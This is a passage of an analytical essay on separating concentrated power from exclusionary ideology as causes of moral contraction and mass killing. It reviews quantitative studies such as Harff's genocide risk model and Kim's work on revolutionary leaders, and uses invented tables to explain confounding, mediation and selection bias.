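# Separating Concentrated Power from Ideology as Causes of Moral Contraction

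## Why power and ideology are hard to tell apart

The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person, group or state treats as mattering for their own sake. Most writing on the subject is about the circle's growth, because slaves, women, foreigners and, more recently, some animals have come to count for more. The circle can also shrink through moral contraction, which is the removal of beings from it or a sharp cut in the weight given to their interests. This can happen within a few years under a single government.

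Moral contraction has two competing explanations. One is concentrated power, meaning rule by one person or a small group whom no court, parliament, party or army can reliably stop. A common form is personalist rule, a dictatorship in which the leader, rather than a party or a junta, controls appointments, policy and the security forces. The other is exclusionary ideology, a belief system that justifies restricting, persecuting or eliminating a category of people. Hitler and Pol Pot each had both, which makes the two causes hard to separate in their cases. If unchecked power causes most of the harm, then courts and divided command protect people whoever holds office. If ideology causes most of it, the ruler's beliefs matter more, and a well-meaning autocrat might be fairly safe. The same question applies to a possible sole controller, one person or small group whose rule over all or most of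 the world depends on AI systems that obey them.

### What researchers can count

Nobody can observe a moral circle directly, so researchers look at what states do to people, and mostly at the worst of it. Leader Maynard (2022), in *Ideology and Mass Killing*, defines mass killings as "large-scale coordinated campaigns of lethal violence which systematically target civilians", and puts the death toll since the start of the twentieth century at between 80 and 200 million people. Scholars can compare such campaigns across countries much more easily than contempt or indifference, because the campaigns have dates, places and perpetrators.

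Killing is also fair evidence that the victims were outside the moral circle. In *Democidal Thinking*, Saucier and Akers (2018) studied statements by the leaders behind 20 campaigns of mass killing, from the French Terror to Rwanda. Ten themes appeared in at least two-thirds of the cases, including dehumanisation and talk of crushing and exterminating, which they note tends to presuppose that the victims' lives do not matter.

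The evidence is only fair, though. One of Leader Maynard's four main cases is the Allied bombing of German and Japanese cities in the Second World War. A commander who orders such a raid may still take the victims' interests into account, granting that the deaths are terrible but judging that victory is worth them.

The cut-off for "mass" is arbitrary too, as Leader Maynard concedes. Scholars have set it at 50,000 deaths over five years, 5,000 in one campaign, or 1,000 in a year. Saucier and Akers chose a low threshold because many small indigenous societies never had 50,000 members.

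A count of dead civilians is also an incomplete measure of moral contraction. A government that lets a famine continue in a province it does not care about may cause more deaths than a massacre would, without leaving an order for historians to find. A law that strips a minority of citizenship and bars its members from court may kill nobody in the year it passes, but it is a very clear case of moral contraction. The data also exclude animals.

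These gaps probably bias the comparison. Large-scale killing requires an organisation and a government able to direct it, whereas an elected parliament can quickly pass a discriminatory law. A measure based on killing may therefore make concentrated power look more important than a broader measure would.

### Four routes

Concentrated power and exclusionary ideology can end up in the same regime, with a persecution to follow, by at least four routes.

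Selection means that some kinds of people are more likely than others to seek, win and keep power. A party convinced that a minority is poisoning the nation has little interest in being a junior coalition partner. It wants an office whose decisions nobody can veto, and it will take risks to win one that a party focused on building roads would not take.

Power has an enabling effect when it lets a ruler act on beliefs he already held. Saucier and Akers note that Hitler had already set out the mindset in *Mein Kampf* in the 1920s. He had readers then, but he did not control a state until 1933.

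Change through power occurs when holding power changes the holder's own beliefs and concern for others. For example, a president might take office sincerely worried about prison conditions, but fifteen years in office among people who never contradict him could lead him to the exclusionary belief that every prisoner is a personal enemy.

Rulers also adopt an ideology because it is useful. Slobodan Milošević, a career communist official, took up Serbian nationalism in the late 1980s and used it to push aside his rivals. How much of it he believed made little difference to its victims. Leader Maynard argues more generally that once an ideology is established in a state's institutions, it influences the conduct of people who do not believe in it, because they are under pressure to act as if they did.

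All four routes leave much the same record: a strong ruler, an exclusionary doctrine and a persecuted group. Scholars therefore interpret that record in opposite ways. Some treat ideology as the main cause. Others, whom Leader Maynard calls sceptics and argues against, regard radical ideologies as largely a symptom of deeper causes such as war, social upheaval or authoritarian institutions. In a study of 126 political crises, the political scientist Barbara Harff used a yes-or-no coding of the ruling elite's ideology. Such a coding does not by itself distinguish believers from opportunists, or lifelong believers from recent converts.

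### One hundred invented regimes

A made-up example shows why more data of the same kind would not settle the matter. Suppose someone sorts 100 regimes by whether power was concentrated and whether the rulers held an exclusionary ideology, then counts how many went on to a moral contraction.

| Regime | Number | Contractions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated power and exclusionary ideology | 40 | 20 | 50% |
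| Concentrated power only | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Exclusionary ideology only | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Neither | 40 | 1 | 2.5% |

Moral contraction occurred in 21 of the 50 regimes with concentrated power (42%) and in 3 of the 50 with dispersed power (6%), a raw gap of 36 percentage points.

But 40 of the 50 concentrated regimes were also exclusionary, compared with only 10 of the 50 dispersed ones, so the raw gap mixes the two causes. The usual remedy is to compare regimes with the same ideology. Among exclusionary regimes, the rate is 20% under dispersed power and 50% under concentrated power, a gap of 30 points. Among the rest, the rates are 2.5% and 10%, a gap of 7.5 points. Half of all the regimes are exclusionary, so the two gaps count equally and average 18.75 points, or about 19. Adjusting for ideology cuts the apparent effect of power nearly in half.

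Whether 19 is a better answer than 36 depends on how the regimes arose. Suppose ideology came first, so that people with exclusionary beliefs were more likely to build dictatorships and also more likely to persecute, whether or not they succeeded in building one. Ideology is then a confounder, meaning that it influences both the supposed cause (power) and the outcome (persecution) and so distorts the link between them. In that case, part of the 36 points is due to ideology, and 19 is the right figure for power, provided there are no other confounders.

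If power came first, and ruling without limits led people to adopt exclusionary beliefs or find them useful, then ideology is a mediator, a factor through which a cause produces its effect. Adjusting for ideology would remove part of the effect being studied, a mistake that *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) calls overcontrol bias. In that case, the total effect of concentrating power is the full 36 points, and the 19 points are only the effect power would have if ideology were held fixed.

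The counts are identical in both stories, so deciding which story is true requires information from outside the data. Pearce and Lawlor (2017), in *Causal inference*, retell a medical version. In a set of trial results, a drug appears to lower survival overall but raises it among men and among women separately. The drug cannot change anyone's sex, so the separate figures are the right ones. If the two groups were instead "high blood pressure after treatment" and "low blood pressure after treatment", with the same numbers, the overall figure would be the right one, because the drug affects blood pressure.

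One way to separate ideology from power is to check which came first. Hitler published *Mein Kampf* years before he took office, which is good evidence that his views were not a by-product of holding it. For most regimes the record is thinner, and *Exploring causality from observational data* warns that confounders and mediators are especially hard to distinguish when all the variables were recorded at about the same time. Researchers face this problem when they code a regime's ideology and its power structure for the same year. Even knowing the order of events is not always enough, because *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) gives cases in which adjusting for a factor that precedes the supposed cause still produces a wrong answer.

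Power and ideology very likely influence each other. For example, a movement that is already somewhat hostile to a minority wins power, then becomes more hostile once nobody can object. If so, the effect of power most likely lies between 19 and 36 points, and the counts alone are not enough to narrow that range.

Estimating only the effect of power with ideology held constant can also mislead if a third factor, such as a lost war, contributes to both the ideology and the persecution. If concentrated power tends to produce exclusionary ideology, then a regime that became exclusionary without concentrated power probably did so for another reason, and a lost war is a likely one. But a lost war also makes persecution more likely by itself. The 20% rate among the "exclusionary only" regimes would then be partly due to defeat, and the comparison would understate the effect of power. Cinelli and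 colleagues show that this bias arises even when the third factor is unrelated to power.

### The two small cells

Even if everyone agreed that ideology came first, the figure of 19 would be weakly supported, because the adjustment depends on regimes that had one cause without the other, and there are only ten of each kind. This problem is called a lack of overlap, meaning that some combinations of the two causes have too few cases for a fair comparison.

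The adjusted effect depends heavily on how historians classify a single regime. If a historian decided that the one contraction among the "concentrated only" regimes was a misreading of the archives, the effect would drop from 19 points to about 14. A second contraction in that group would raise it to about 24. The same change in a cell of forty regimes would move the effect by little more than a point. If both small cells were empty, so that concentrated power and exclusionary ideology always occurred together, no statistical method could separate their effects.

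Real data on regimes have this weakness even before ideology is considered. King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, took 5,814 country-years from a widely used dataset and hypothetically switched each one from full democracy to autocracy or the reverse, leaving infant mortality, trade openness and other measured features unchanged. They then checked whether each hypothetical case fell within the range of combinations in the data. Only 28.4% did. An autocratic Poland in 1990 was within the range because there had been autocracies much like it, but an autocratic Canada in 1996 was not, because no autocracy resembled Canada closely enough. About 53% of the democracies switched to autocracy fell within the range, compared with fewer than 18% of the autocracies switched to democracy.

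For the cases that fail, a statistical program still produces an estimate, but it comes mostly from the model's assumptions. King and Zeng measured degrees of democracy, which is not quite the same as concentrated power. Still, splitting their countries again by ideology could only leave even fewer comparable cases.

### When both causes are needed

The average of 19 points hides an interaction in the invented table, meaning that the joint effect of the two causes differs from the sum of their separate effects. Regimes with neither cause contract 2.5% of the time. Concentrated power alone adds 7.5 points to that rate, and exclusionary ideology alone adds 17.5. If the two effects simply added up, regimes with both causes would contract 27.5% of the time. They contract 50% of the time, and the extra 22.5 points are the interaction.

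If we assume that every gap between the percentages is causal, we can convert them into numbers of regimes. Of the 20 contractions among the forty regimes with both causes, 1 would have happened anyway, 3 come from power alone, 7 from ideology alone, and 9 needed both. Without concentrated power, the rate in these forty regimes would fall to 20%, leaving 8 contractions and removing 12, or 60% of them. With power but without ideology, the rate would fall to 10%, leaving 4 contractions and removing 16, or 80%. Power therefore accounts for 60% of the contractions and ideology for 80%. These shares add up to more than 100% because the nine joint cases count toward both.

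Epidemiologists have known this pattern for decades. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, give a lung cancer example in which smoking and asbestos together produce a risk of 35 per 1,000, while adding their separate effects would predict 14. They also caution that such totals can understate how many people fall ill only when exposed to both, because people who would fall ill from either exposure alone offset them. By the same reasoning, nine is a minimum for the joint cases among the regimes, provided that neither cause ever prevents a contraction.

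The question "which cause matters more?" may therefore have no single answer. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, illustrate this with yellow shanks, a trait that certain fowl develop if they have the right genes and also eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees yellow shanks in only one and concludes that the trait is genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only the susceptible strain and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, concludes that the trait comes from diet. Both farmers observed correctly, but Rothman and Greenland write that there is "no reasonable way to allocate a portion of the causation" to genes or to environment.

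Historians of persecution can easily end up like the two farmers. One who studies only dictatorships will find that ideology separates the murderous from the merely corrupt. In the invented table, it raises the rate from 10% to 50%. Another who studies exclusionary movements under different constitutions will find that the outcome depends on whether anyone could stop them. In the table, the rate rises from 20% to 50% when no one can. How strong one cause looks depends on how common the other is. If nearly every leader held exclusionary beliefs, limits on power would seem to explain everything.

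A better question is how many contractions would disappear if one of the causes were removed. That question has an answer for any given set of regimes, and in this set it is 12 or 16, depending on which cause is removed. It is also closer to what someone designing institutions needs to know.

Leader Maynard also argues that the causes interact. He holds that a hardline ideology is necessary for mass killing but never sufficient, and that it usually combines with a political crisis. His example is the Ottoman Empire, whose leaders feared in 1915 that Armenians would side with Russia. Other European empires had similar fears about minorities but did not try to annihilate them. The comparison is persuasive evidence that wartime fear did not produce genocide by itself. His claim that hardline ideology is necessary depends more on definitions. He counts any distinctive political worldview as an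 ideology, and the hardline ideas he has in mind are largely about security, such as the belief that a group of civilians is a threat. A scholar who counts only explicit doctrines of exclusion will find more killings without an exclusionary ideology.

### The people who never won

Almost everything historians know about how rulers use unchecked power comes from the people who gained it, and this selection can create an apparent relationship where none exists or hide a real one.

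Pearl gives a simple illustration using two coin tosses. Normally, the result of one gives no information about the other. But if a truthful witness reports that at least one coin is a tail, and the first turns out to be a head, the second must be a tail. Excluding the tosses with two heads creates this link, even though neither coin influences the other.

The coin example also applies to contenders for power. Suppose there are 400 of them, half with exclusionary beliefs and half ruthless, and the two traits are unrelated, so each combination has 100 people. Either trait is enough to win, and the 100 with neither lose. Ruthless rulers go on to persecute 40% of the time and the others 10%, whatever they believe, so beliefs have no effect on persecution. Among the 200 winners with exclusionary beliefs, half are ruthless, and the rate of persecution is 25%. The 100 winners without such beliefs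 are all ruthless, and their rate is 40%. A historian who studied only the winners would wrongly conclude that exclusionary ideology makes rulers gentler. Cinelli and colleagues call this selection bias. With other numbers, it could make a real effect of ideology appear to be zero.

Studying only the regimes that killed is a related mistake, because a theme found in all of them may also be common among peaceful governments. To check for this, Saucier and Akers looked for leaders who had grievances against another group and newly gained power to act on them, but who did not resort to mass killing. They found four cases with enough documents: Nelson Mandela in South Africa, Lech Wałęsa in Poland, Corazon Aquino in the Philippines, and George Washington and his colleagues after the American Revolution. Very little of the killers' rhetoric appeared in these leaders' statements, which is evidence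 that the mindset is not just how politicians talk in a crisis. The comparison does much less to separate ideology from power, because none of the four ruled as a dictator.

A sample that includes only people who won power is least useful for studying whether power changes people. To learn whether holding office altered someone's concern for others, researchers need to observe that person, or someone very similar, out of office.

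### Designs that could help

Separating the two causes requires situations in which one changed while the other stayed roughly the same, such as when the same ruler governed under different limits. Leopold II was a constitutional monarch in Belgium and an absolute one in the Congo, so his character and upbringing cannot explain a difference in how he treated the two populations. The comparison is weaker because the populations also differed, and a ruler may have placed one of them outside the moral circle from the start.

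Comparing a regime before and after a change holds the country and much of its history constant. Mussolini stayed in power while Italy's official doctrine on race shifted, and the Soviet Communist Party kept its doctrine after Stalin died. But other events in the same years, such as a new alliance or a war, could also explain any difference between the two periods.

Researchers can compare similar crises under different national ideologies by matching countries, such as Côte d'Ivoire and Rwanda. But the match is never complete, and with only two countries, any other difference between them could also explain the different outcomes.

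Random assignment deals with selection directly. If a coin toss decides who gets power, the powerful and the powerless start out alike on average, including in their beliefs, and a later difference in how they treat others is an effect of the power. But an experimenter can only give a volunteer a little power for a short time, such as control over a few other people's pay for an hour, and has to extrapolate from that to a head of state who has gone unchallenged for decades.

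## Harff's study of 126 political crises

The best-known attempt to measure power and ideology side by side began in 1998, when the US Central Intelligence Agency commissioned research on early warning of genocide. In *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, Harff (2003) asked why some political crises end in mass murder when most do not. She studied 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. Of these, 35 led to genocide or politicide, her term for the mass murder of people targeted mainly for their political opposition. She then looked for ways those 35 crises had differed from the other 91 before the killing began.

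Harff's definition requires a sustained policy, by a government or by a rival authority in a civil war, that aims to destroy a group in whole or in part. It sets no minimum death toll. Iran's killing of about 900 Baha'is counts, but the 1982 massacres in Beirut's Sabra and Shatila refugee camps were too brief to count. The definition is closer to moral contraction than a body count would be, because it depends on what the authorities were trying to do to the group. Her list omits the famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward, and its 1955 start date excludes both Hitler and Stalin. She also left out Equatorial Guinea, where Francisco Macías Nguema ran an extreme personal dictatorship in the 1970s, because the country had fewer than 500,000 people.

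### Six risk factors

Harff used logistic regression, which works with odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of .20 means odds of .20/.80, or .25. Each risk factor has a coefficient *b*, and its presence multiplies the odds by *e* to the power *b*. This multiplier is called the odds ratio, and a value of 1 means the factor has no effect.

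| Risk factor | Odds ratio | p-value | Probability of genocide if it is the only risk factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | 3.50 | .03 | .090 |
| An earlier genocide since 1955 | 3.39 | .09 | .090 |
| Low trade openness | 2.58 | under .01 | .070 |
| Ruling elite from an ethnic minority | 2.56 | .09 | .069 |
| Exclusionary ideology | 2.55 | .07 | .069 |
| Heavy political upheaval in the past 15 years | 1.70 | .05 | .047 |

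Hazlett points out in *New Lessons Learned?*, a 2011 reanalysis, that the figure of 3.50 for autocracy is a misprint for 3.40. The published coefficient is 1.223, and *e* to that power is 3.40.

The study's 35 genocides are too few to show whether concentrated power or ideology matters more. Autocracy has a larger odds ratio than ideology and a smaller p-value, which is the chance of seeing an association at least this strong if the factor made no difference. But the coefficients and p-values imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 1.1 to 10 for autocracy and 0.9 to 7 for ideology, which overlap almost entirely.

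Harff refitted the model with other measures of ethnic division and international ties, and once with infant mortality added. The odds ratio for autocracy was higher than the one for ideology in every version, ranging from 2.85 to 3.66 compared with 2.26 to 2.55. This suggests that the result doesn't depend heavily on her choice of control variables, but it doesn't rule out errors in the measures of autocracy and ideology, because every version used the same crises and the same classification of regimes.

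The most quoted result is the model's accuracy. With a probability of .25 as the threshold for predicting genocide, the model correctly identified 26 of the 35 genocides (74%) and 66 of the other 91 crises (73%). It also raised 25 false alarms, so only about half of its warnings were right. Never predicting genocide would have been correct for about 72% of the crises, but useless for prevention. The 74% was measured on the same crises Harff used to fit the model, and it reflects all six factors together. A model can forecast well even when the effects of two of its factors can't be separated.

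### Autocracy and ideology together

The coefficients allow the kind of comparison that the invented regimes illustrated. A crisis with none of the six risk factors has a .028 probability of genocide, or odds of about .029. Autocracy alone multiplies those odds by 3.40, which gives a probability of .09. Exclusionary ideology alone has a coefficient of .937, which multiplies the odds by 2.55 and gives a probability of .07. With both, the odds are .029 × 3.40 × 2.55, or .25, and the probability is .20.

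Autocracy alone raises the probability by .062, from .028 to .090. Harff writes that it increases the probability "by .090", but that would make the total .118, which does not fit the coefficient. Ideology raises the probability by .041. Adding both increases to the starting risk gives only .13, well short of .20.

The extra .07 comes from the model's formula. Any two factors that each multiply the odds will produce a surplus of this kind when the starting risk is low. The published model has no interaction term, meaning a coefficient that applies only when both factors are present, so the .07 is not evidence that unchecked power and exclusionary beliefs are more dangerous in combination.

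The same formula gives the opposite result when the starting risk is high. Harff puts the probability of genocide at .90 for a crisis with all six risk factors. Dividing out the multipliers for autocracy and ideology gives the other figures in the right-hand column.

| | No other risk factor | All four other risk factors |
|---|---|---|
| Neither autocracy nor exclusionary ideology | .03 | .51 |
| Exclusionary ideology only | .07 | .73 |
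| Autocracy only | .09 | .78 |
| Both | .20 | .90 |
| Both, if the separate increases simply added up | .13 | 1.00 |

With the same coefficients, autocracy and ideology seem to reinforce each other in a mild crisis and to weaken each other's effects in a severe one, so neither pattern is a finding about regimes.

The table is more useful for estimating the effect of removing one cause. If the coefficients are causal, then in a crisis with both causes and no other risk factors, removing autocracy would cut the risk of genocide from 20% to 7%, and removing the ideology would cut it to 9%. Either change would prevent more than half of the genocides in such crises. Given the confidence intervals, the difference between 7% and 9% is far too small to show that one cause matters more than the other.

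### How the ideology measure works

All of this assumes that the ideology variable measures beliefs and the autocracy variable measures power. Harff defines an exclusionary ideology much as the term is used here. She cites the sociologist Helen Fein's description of such doctrines as myths that place victims "outside the sanctioned universe of obligation", which is very nearly the moral circle under another name. In practice she needed a yes or no for every regime, and she gave a yes to five kinds:

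- strict Marxist-Leninist states, such as East Germany and North Korea
- states governed by Islamic law, such as Iran and Saudi Arabia
- rigidly anticommunist regimes, such as South Korea until the 1980s
- regimes with a doctrine of ethnic superiority or exclusivity, such as South Africa under apartheid
- strict secular nationalists who kept religious movements out of politics, as in Turkey and Egypt

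The exceptions in Harff's coding of exclusionary ideology show the problem. Harff did not count communist states as exclusionary if they tolerated some civil society organisations or allowed significant free enterprise. By this standard, Poland was never exclusionary under communist rule, and Hungary stopped being so after the 1960s. Harff did not count Bahrain or Oman as exclusionary either, because they allowed some expression of other religions.

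These are sensible judgements about which governments were dangerous, but they are partly judgements about power. The ruling parties did not fully control the church in Poland or private businesses in Hungary. A communist party that accepted such limits moved out of the exclusionary group even if its doctrine had not changed, while one that crushed every independent organisation stayed in. The ideology variable therefore partly measures how far rulers had concentrated power, and its odds ratio of 2.55 probably includes part of power's effect. Nobody can tell from the published figures how large that part is.

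Hindsight may also have biased the classifications. Harff made them herself from political handbooks, and a second team repeated the work and settled disagreements with further sources. This guards against carelessness but not hindsight, because both Harff and the second team could have known which regimes had gone on to kill. For example, Indonesia's state doctrine under Suharto, Pancasila, includes national unity and social justice among its principles. A coder who had never heard of the massacres of 1965–66 might have hesitated to call it exclusionary.

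The autocracy variable is also too broad for this report's question. It comes from Polity, a dataset that scores countries on how they choose leaders, how far citizens can take part in politics and what limits the executive faces. An autocracy in this sense may be a personal dictatorship, a junta that shares power among generals, or a party whose central committee can dismiss the leader, and only some of these are concentrated power as defined here. If the danger comes mainly from rulers whom nobody can stop, grouping them with constrained autocrats makes concentrated power look like a weaker cause than it is.

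### Too few exclusionary democracies

Harff checked whether her risk factors were correlated and found that exclusionary ideologies were twice as common among autocracies as among democracies. She judged the association too weak to affect the model's stability. This is a reasonable check on whether the coefficients are unstable when one variable changes, but it doesn't show whether ideology is a confounder or a mediator, and so whether she was right to adjust for it.

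Her watch list of 25 countries with armed conflicts around 2001 illustrates how uneven the comparison is. Counting Afghanistan under the Taliban, she classed five of them as autocracies with an exclusionary ideology and six as autocracies without one. Only two, Turkey and Israel, had an exclusionary ideology without autocracy. Any estimate of ideology's effect without concentrated power relies heavily on cases like these two, which differ from Iraq or Burma in many ways besides their form of government.

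The timing of the measurements also weakens the comparison. Harff measured each factor a year before the killing began, to make sure that it was not a result of the killing. But in 1972 Chile was still a democracy under Salvador Allende, and Augusto Pinochet carried out the politicide of 1973 after overthrowing him. The Philippines likewise counts as a democracy because the measurement came before Ferdinand Marcos declared martial law. Both cases enter the regression as mass murder without autocracy, although the killers had just freed themselves from democratic limits. Chile's ideology score has the same problem, because it describes Allende's government rather than Pinochet's.

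### Only countries already in crisis

Harff studied only crises, which avoided pointless comparisons such as Rwanda with Canada. Her odds ratios therefore describe the risk of genocide once a crisis has started, and leave out any effect of power or ideology on whether a crisis starts.

That omission could matter a good deal. Full democracies rarely collapse, but partial democracies, especially poor ones, collapse more often than autocracies. An autocracy's risk of genocide per crisis is about three times that of a partial democracy (.09 against .028). If partial democracies were twice as likely to enter a crisis, an autocracy's risk per country would be only about 1.6 times as high. Compared with a full democracy, an autocracy's risk per country would be far higher than the published odds ratio suggests.

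Ideology can also contribute indirectly. A government whose ideology leads it to ban a minority's parties and seize its land may provoke a rebellion that later becomes the pretext for killing. Harff's data start with the rebellion, so they don't capture how the government's beliefs helped cause it.

Krain (1997) argued in *State-Sponsored Mass Murder* that political openings, such as civil wars and unconstitutional changes of government, predict the onset of genocide better than the concentration of power does. Civil war was his most consistent predictor. This conflicts with Harff's result less than it seems to, because every country in her sample had already had such an opening, and she was asking which openings lead to murder.

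A test of timing also understates the importance of causes that change slowly. A dictator who rules for thirty years and commits genocide in one of them has much the same power in all thirty. His power cannot explain why he chose that year, though it may still be the reason he was able to do it. The same is true of a doctrine that the ruling party has taught since its founding.

### Correcting the timing

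Hazlett found a more basic flaw in Harff's data. For crises that led to genocide, she used information from the year before the killing, which might be long after the crisis began. For the other crises, she used information from around the start. The comparison therefore mixed late-stage crises with early-stage ones, so it was unclear whether the result was the risk for the coming year or for the whole crisis.

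The remedy was to take every measurement from the year before the crisis began and to count each crisis once, which left 124. Autocracy and ideology both became stronger predictors, although they should have weakened if crises themselves tend to make governments more autocratic and more extreme. The odds ratio rose to about 4.6 for autocracy and about 3.7 for ideology, and both now comfortably passed the usual test of significance. Earlier genocide and minority rule lost most of their predictive value. This is the best evidence in the literature on Harff's data that a regime's character before a crisis matters, but it does not show whether the power or the ideology came first.

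Hazlett also built his own model, with nine terms including the size of the army and whether the crisis began with a war. It forecast better than Harff's, classifying about 83% of held-out crises correctly. It is hard to believe as an account of causes, because its coefficients imply that autocracy multiplies the odds of genocide by about 750 and ideology by about 55. Numbers that large usually mean that a model has too many terms for the number of events, in this case 33 genocides. Hazlett warns against interpreting his models causally.

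Harff's year-by-year analysis is more informative. It covers 1,041 country-years of crisis and estimates the chance that genocide would begin the following year. An exclusionary ideology raised that chance from 0.8% to 2.1%. Moving from weak to fairly strong limits on the executive lowered it from 2.4% to 0.6%. Autocracy as such had no significant effect.

Limits on the executive are the part of democracy that bears most directly on concentrated power, and they overlap so much with the autocracy measure that Hazlett says each can nearly stand in for the other. Once the model includes these limits, the autocracy variable covers only what remains, such as whether citizens may vote, so the results do not show that ideology matters and concentrated power does not. The evidence on army size also suggests that power matters. A larger army was associated with a higher risk of genocide where the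 executive faced few limits, and a lower risk where the limits were strong.

Gates and Aydin (2008), in *From Repression to Genocide*, report a similar result from their earlier work, which divided political institutions into popular participation, how leaders gain office, and limits on the executive. Limits on the executive were particularly effective against mass killing, but mass participation by itself made governments more likely to target civilians. If this is right, an elected leader whom no court or parliament can restrain may be more dangerous than people expect in a democracy, and studies that score countries from autocratic to democratic are measuring the wrong thing, or at least too many things at once.

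With other factors held constant, the yearly chance of genocide in a country in crisis fell from about 3% in the mid-1970s to under 0.5% in the 2000s. This drop is larger than the effect of any regime characteristic in Hazlett's yearly model, which is a reason to be less confident in both explanations. Hazlett offers only possible causes for the drop, such as sanctions and more mediation by outsiders.

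### Other definitions of mass killing

The political scientist R. J. Rummel made the boldest claim for power as a cause of government killing: "Power kills; absolute Power kills absolutely". *Development and the Risk of Mass Atrocities* (Hoeffler, 2016) reviews his work and the main cross-national studies that followed. Rummel counted every murder by a government, whether or not it targeted a group, and found that the total was closely linked to an index of state power. But that index took into account whether a regime was communist or totalitarian, as well as how autocratic it was. Because the index included ideology, its correlation with killing cannot show that power was the cause.

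Frank Wayman and Atsushi Tago later separated the effects of regime type and communism. As Hoeffler describes it, they gave each its own variable and ran the analysis on both Rummel's count and Harff's list. Each variable was significant with Rummel's count but not with Harff's list. Wayman and Tago concluded that autocracies, especially communist ones, are more prone to indiscriminate killing than to campaigns against a particular group. This matters for the study of moral contraction because a ruler who starves or shoots people without regard to who they are may give very little weight to anyone outside his own group, without ever having expelled a particular group from the moral circle.

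Some of the apparent protection from dispersed power may come from wealth. In a study of mass killings since 1820, William Easterly and his co-authors found that democracy stopped being a significant predictor once they controlled for income per person. Rich countries tend to be democratic, and they also tend to have better courts and disciplined armies. Hoeffler notes that very few of these studies deal with causes that run in both directions, so she refers to "correlates" of atrocities rather than "causes".

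Unlike Harff's study, Palcu-Johnston's McGill University master's thesis, *The Strategic Versus the Neo-Ideological Model* (2023), includes countries that were not in crisis. Palcu-Johnston used data on 158 countries from 1955 to 2011 to study when governments begin campaigns that kill at least 1,000 members of a targeted group. An exclusionary ideology doubled the odds that a government would begin such a campaign. A country's position on the Polity scale made no significant difference.

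This result is weaker evidence for ideology than it appears. The estimate for regime type is very imprecise. On the published standard error, going from the most democratic score to the most autocratic could cut the odds to a quarter or triple them. The model also controls for press freedom, one of the checks that concentrated power removes. In the main model, going from a free press to an unfree one multiplied the odds by more than four, although this effect disappeared when Palcu-Johnston used measurements from the same year as the killing. The ideology variable is an updated version of Harff's and keeps her exemption for the more tolerant communist states.

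Palcu-Johnston had expected exclusionary beliefs to do the most harm when leaders felt threatened, because a government that already despises a minority will readily see it as an enemy in wartime. None of the tests of this was statistically significant, whether the threat was a civil war, a coup or an assassination, but the margins of error are wide enough to allow for a moderate effect. The models included interactions between ideology and threats, but not between ideology and power.

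### Looking for combinations

Williams (2016), in *More Lessons Learned from the Holocaust*, examined combinations of factors directly by applying qualitative comparative analysis to 139 crises from an updated version of Harff's data. Forty of these crises involved genocide or politicide. The method treats each factor as either present or absent, lists the combinations that occur, and uses logic to find the simplest ones that lead to the outcome.

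| | Crises | Genocides | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | 107 | 38 | 36% |
| No autocracy | 32 | 2 | 6% |
| Exclusionary ideology | 47 | 25 | 53% |
| No exclusionary ideology | 92 | 15 | 16% |

In these raw figures, the ranking of the two causes depends on the measure. Ideology has the larger gap in rates (37 percentage points against 29), but autocracy has the larger odds ratio (about 8.3 against 5.8). Ideology is more useful for deciding which crises to watch first, since more than half of the exclusionary regimes in crisis went on to commit genocide. Autocracy was present in 95% of the genocides, which makes it closer to a necessary condition.

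Williams calls autocracy a necessary condition on that basis. The claim is a little too strong, because 70% of the crises without genocide also occurred in autocracies, and a condition that common will be present in most outcomes of any kind. He also measured most factors in the first year of the killing, whereas Harff used the year before. A leader who abolished democracy and began killing in the same year can therefore count as an autocrat. This helps classify cases like Pinochet's but makes it harder to tell which came first.

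Harff's two main combinations both start with an autocracy in which the rulers' ethnicity is a contentious political issue. Of the 23 such crises that also involved an exclusionary ideology, 19 became genocides. Of the 27 that also involved severe political upheaval, 20 did, and many crises belong to both groups. On this evidence, upheaval can replace ideology in leading an autocracy to mass murder, but hardly anything can replace autocracy. Feeling threatened may be enough to make rulers kill without a doctrine.

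That account is plausible and more interesting than a comparison of two coefficients, but it is fragile. Six yes-or-no factors produce 64 possible combinations, so the 126 crises average about two per combination, and Williams had to decide how to treat combinations that sometimes led to genocide and sometimes did not. He found five routes to genocide. Only one can occur without autocracy, and the only genocide that it alone explains is Pakistan's campaign against Baluchi separatists in the 1970s.

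## Leaders who came to power by revolution

Harff's data cover regimes but not the people who run them. If selection matters, some routes to power should bring in more dangerous rulers than others, and revolution is the obvious one to examine. Most people who join a small movement against a functioning state fail, so those who join are probably unusually committed to a cause and unusually willing to gamble.

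Kim (2016), in *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing*, compared leaders by their route to power in 162 countries from 1955 to 2004. He identified mass killings from an updated version of Harff's list of genocides and politicides and recorded the year each began.

| How the leader came to power | Share of country-years | Mass killings begun | Per 100 country-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| By regular means | 70% | 16 | 0.3 |
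| By a coup or other irregular means, without a revolution | 17% | 8 | 0.8 |
| By revolution | 13% | 17 | 2.0 |

Revolutionary leaders held office in 13% of the country-years but began 17 of the 41 mass killings. (Kim's text gives 18, but his tables show 17, which also fits the 41% he reports.) At least 68 of the 85 revolutionary leaders started no mass killing in the period.

After adjustment for war, income, regime type, recent instability and ethnic division, a revolutionary leader's odds of starting a mass killing in a given year were still about 4.3 times those of a leader who took office by regular means (95% confidence interval roughly 1.8 to 10). As a probability, the yearly risk was 1.3% under revolutionary leaders and 0.3% under all others, a difference nearly as large as the one Kim found for an ongoing civil war. He also ran the model with all 2,048 combinations of his control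 variables, and the estimate was positive and significant every time. As with Harff's variants, though, every version used the same killings and the same labels.

Another of Kim's checks is more useful for separating causes. He compared each country only with itself at other times, which removes the effect of anything permanent about the country, such as its geography or colonial history. The odds ratio rose to about 7. But only the 24 countries that had a mass killing contributed to this estimate, and its interval runs from about 1.3 to 40.

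### The comparison with coup leaders

Revolutionaries and officers who stage coups both usually break the rules to take power. If people willing to seize power illegally were simply more willing to kill, both groups should be dangerous. In Kim's main model, irregular leaders who were not revolutionaries had only about 1.3 times the odds of regular leaders, a difference that was not statistically significant. When he excluded regular leaders, revolutionaries had about 3.5 times the odds of other irregular leaders.

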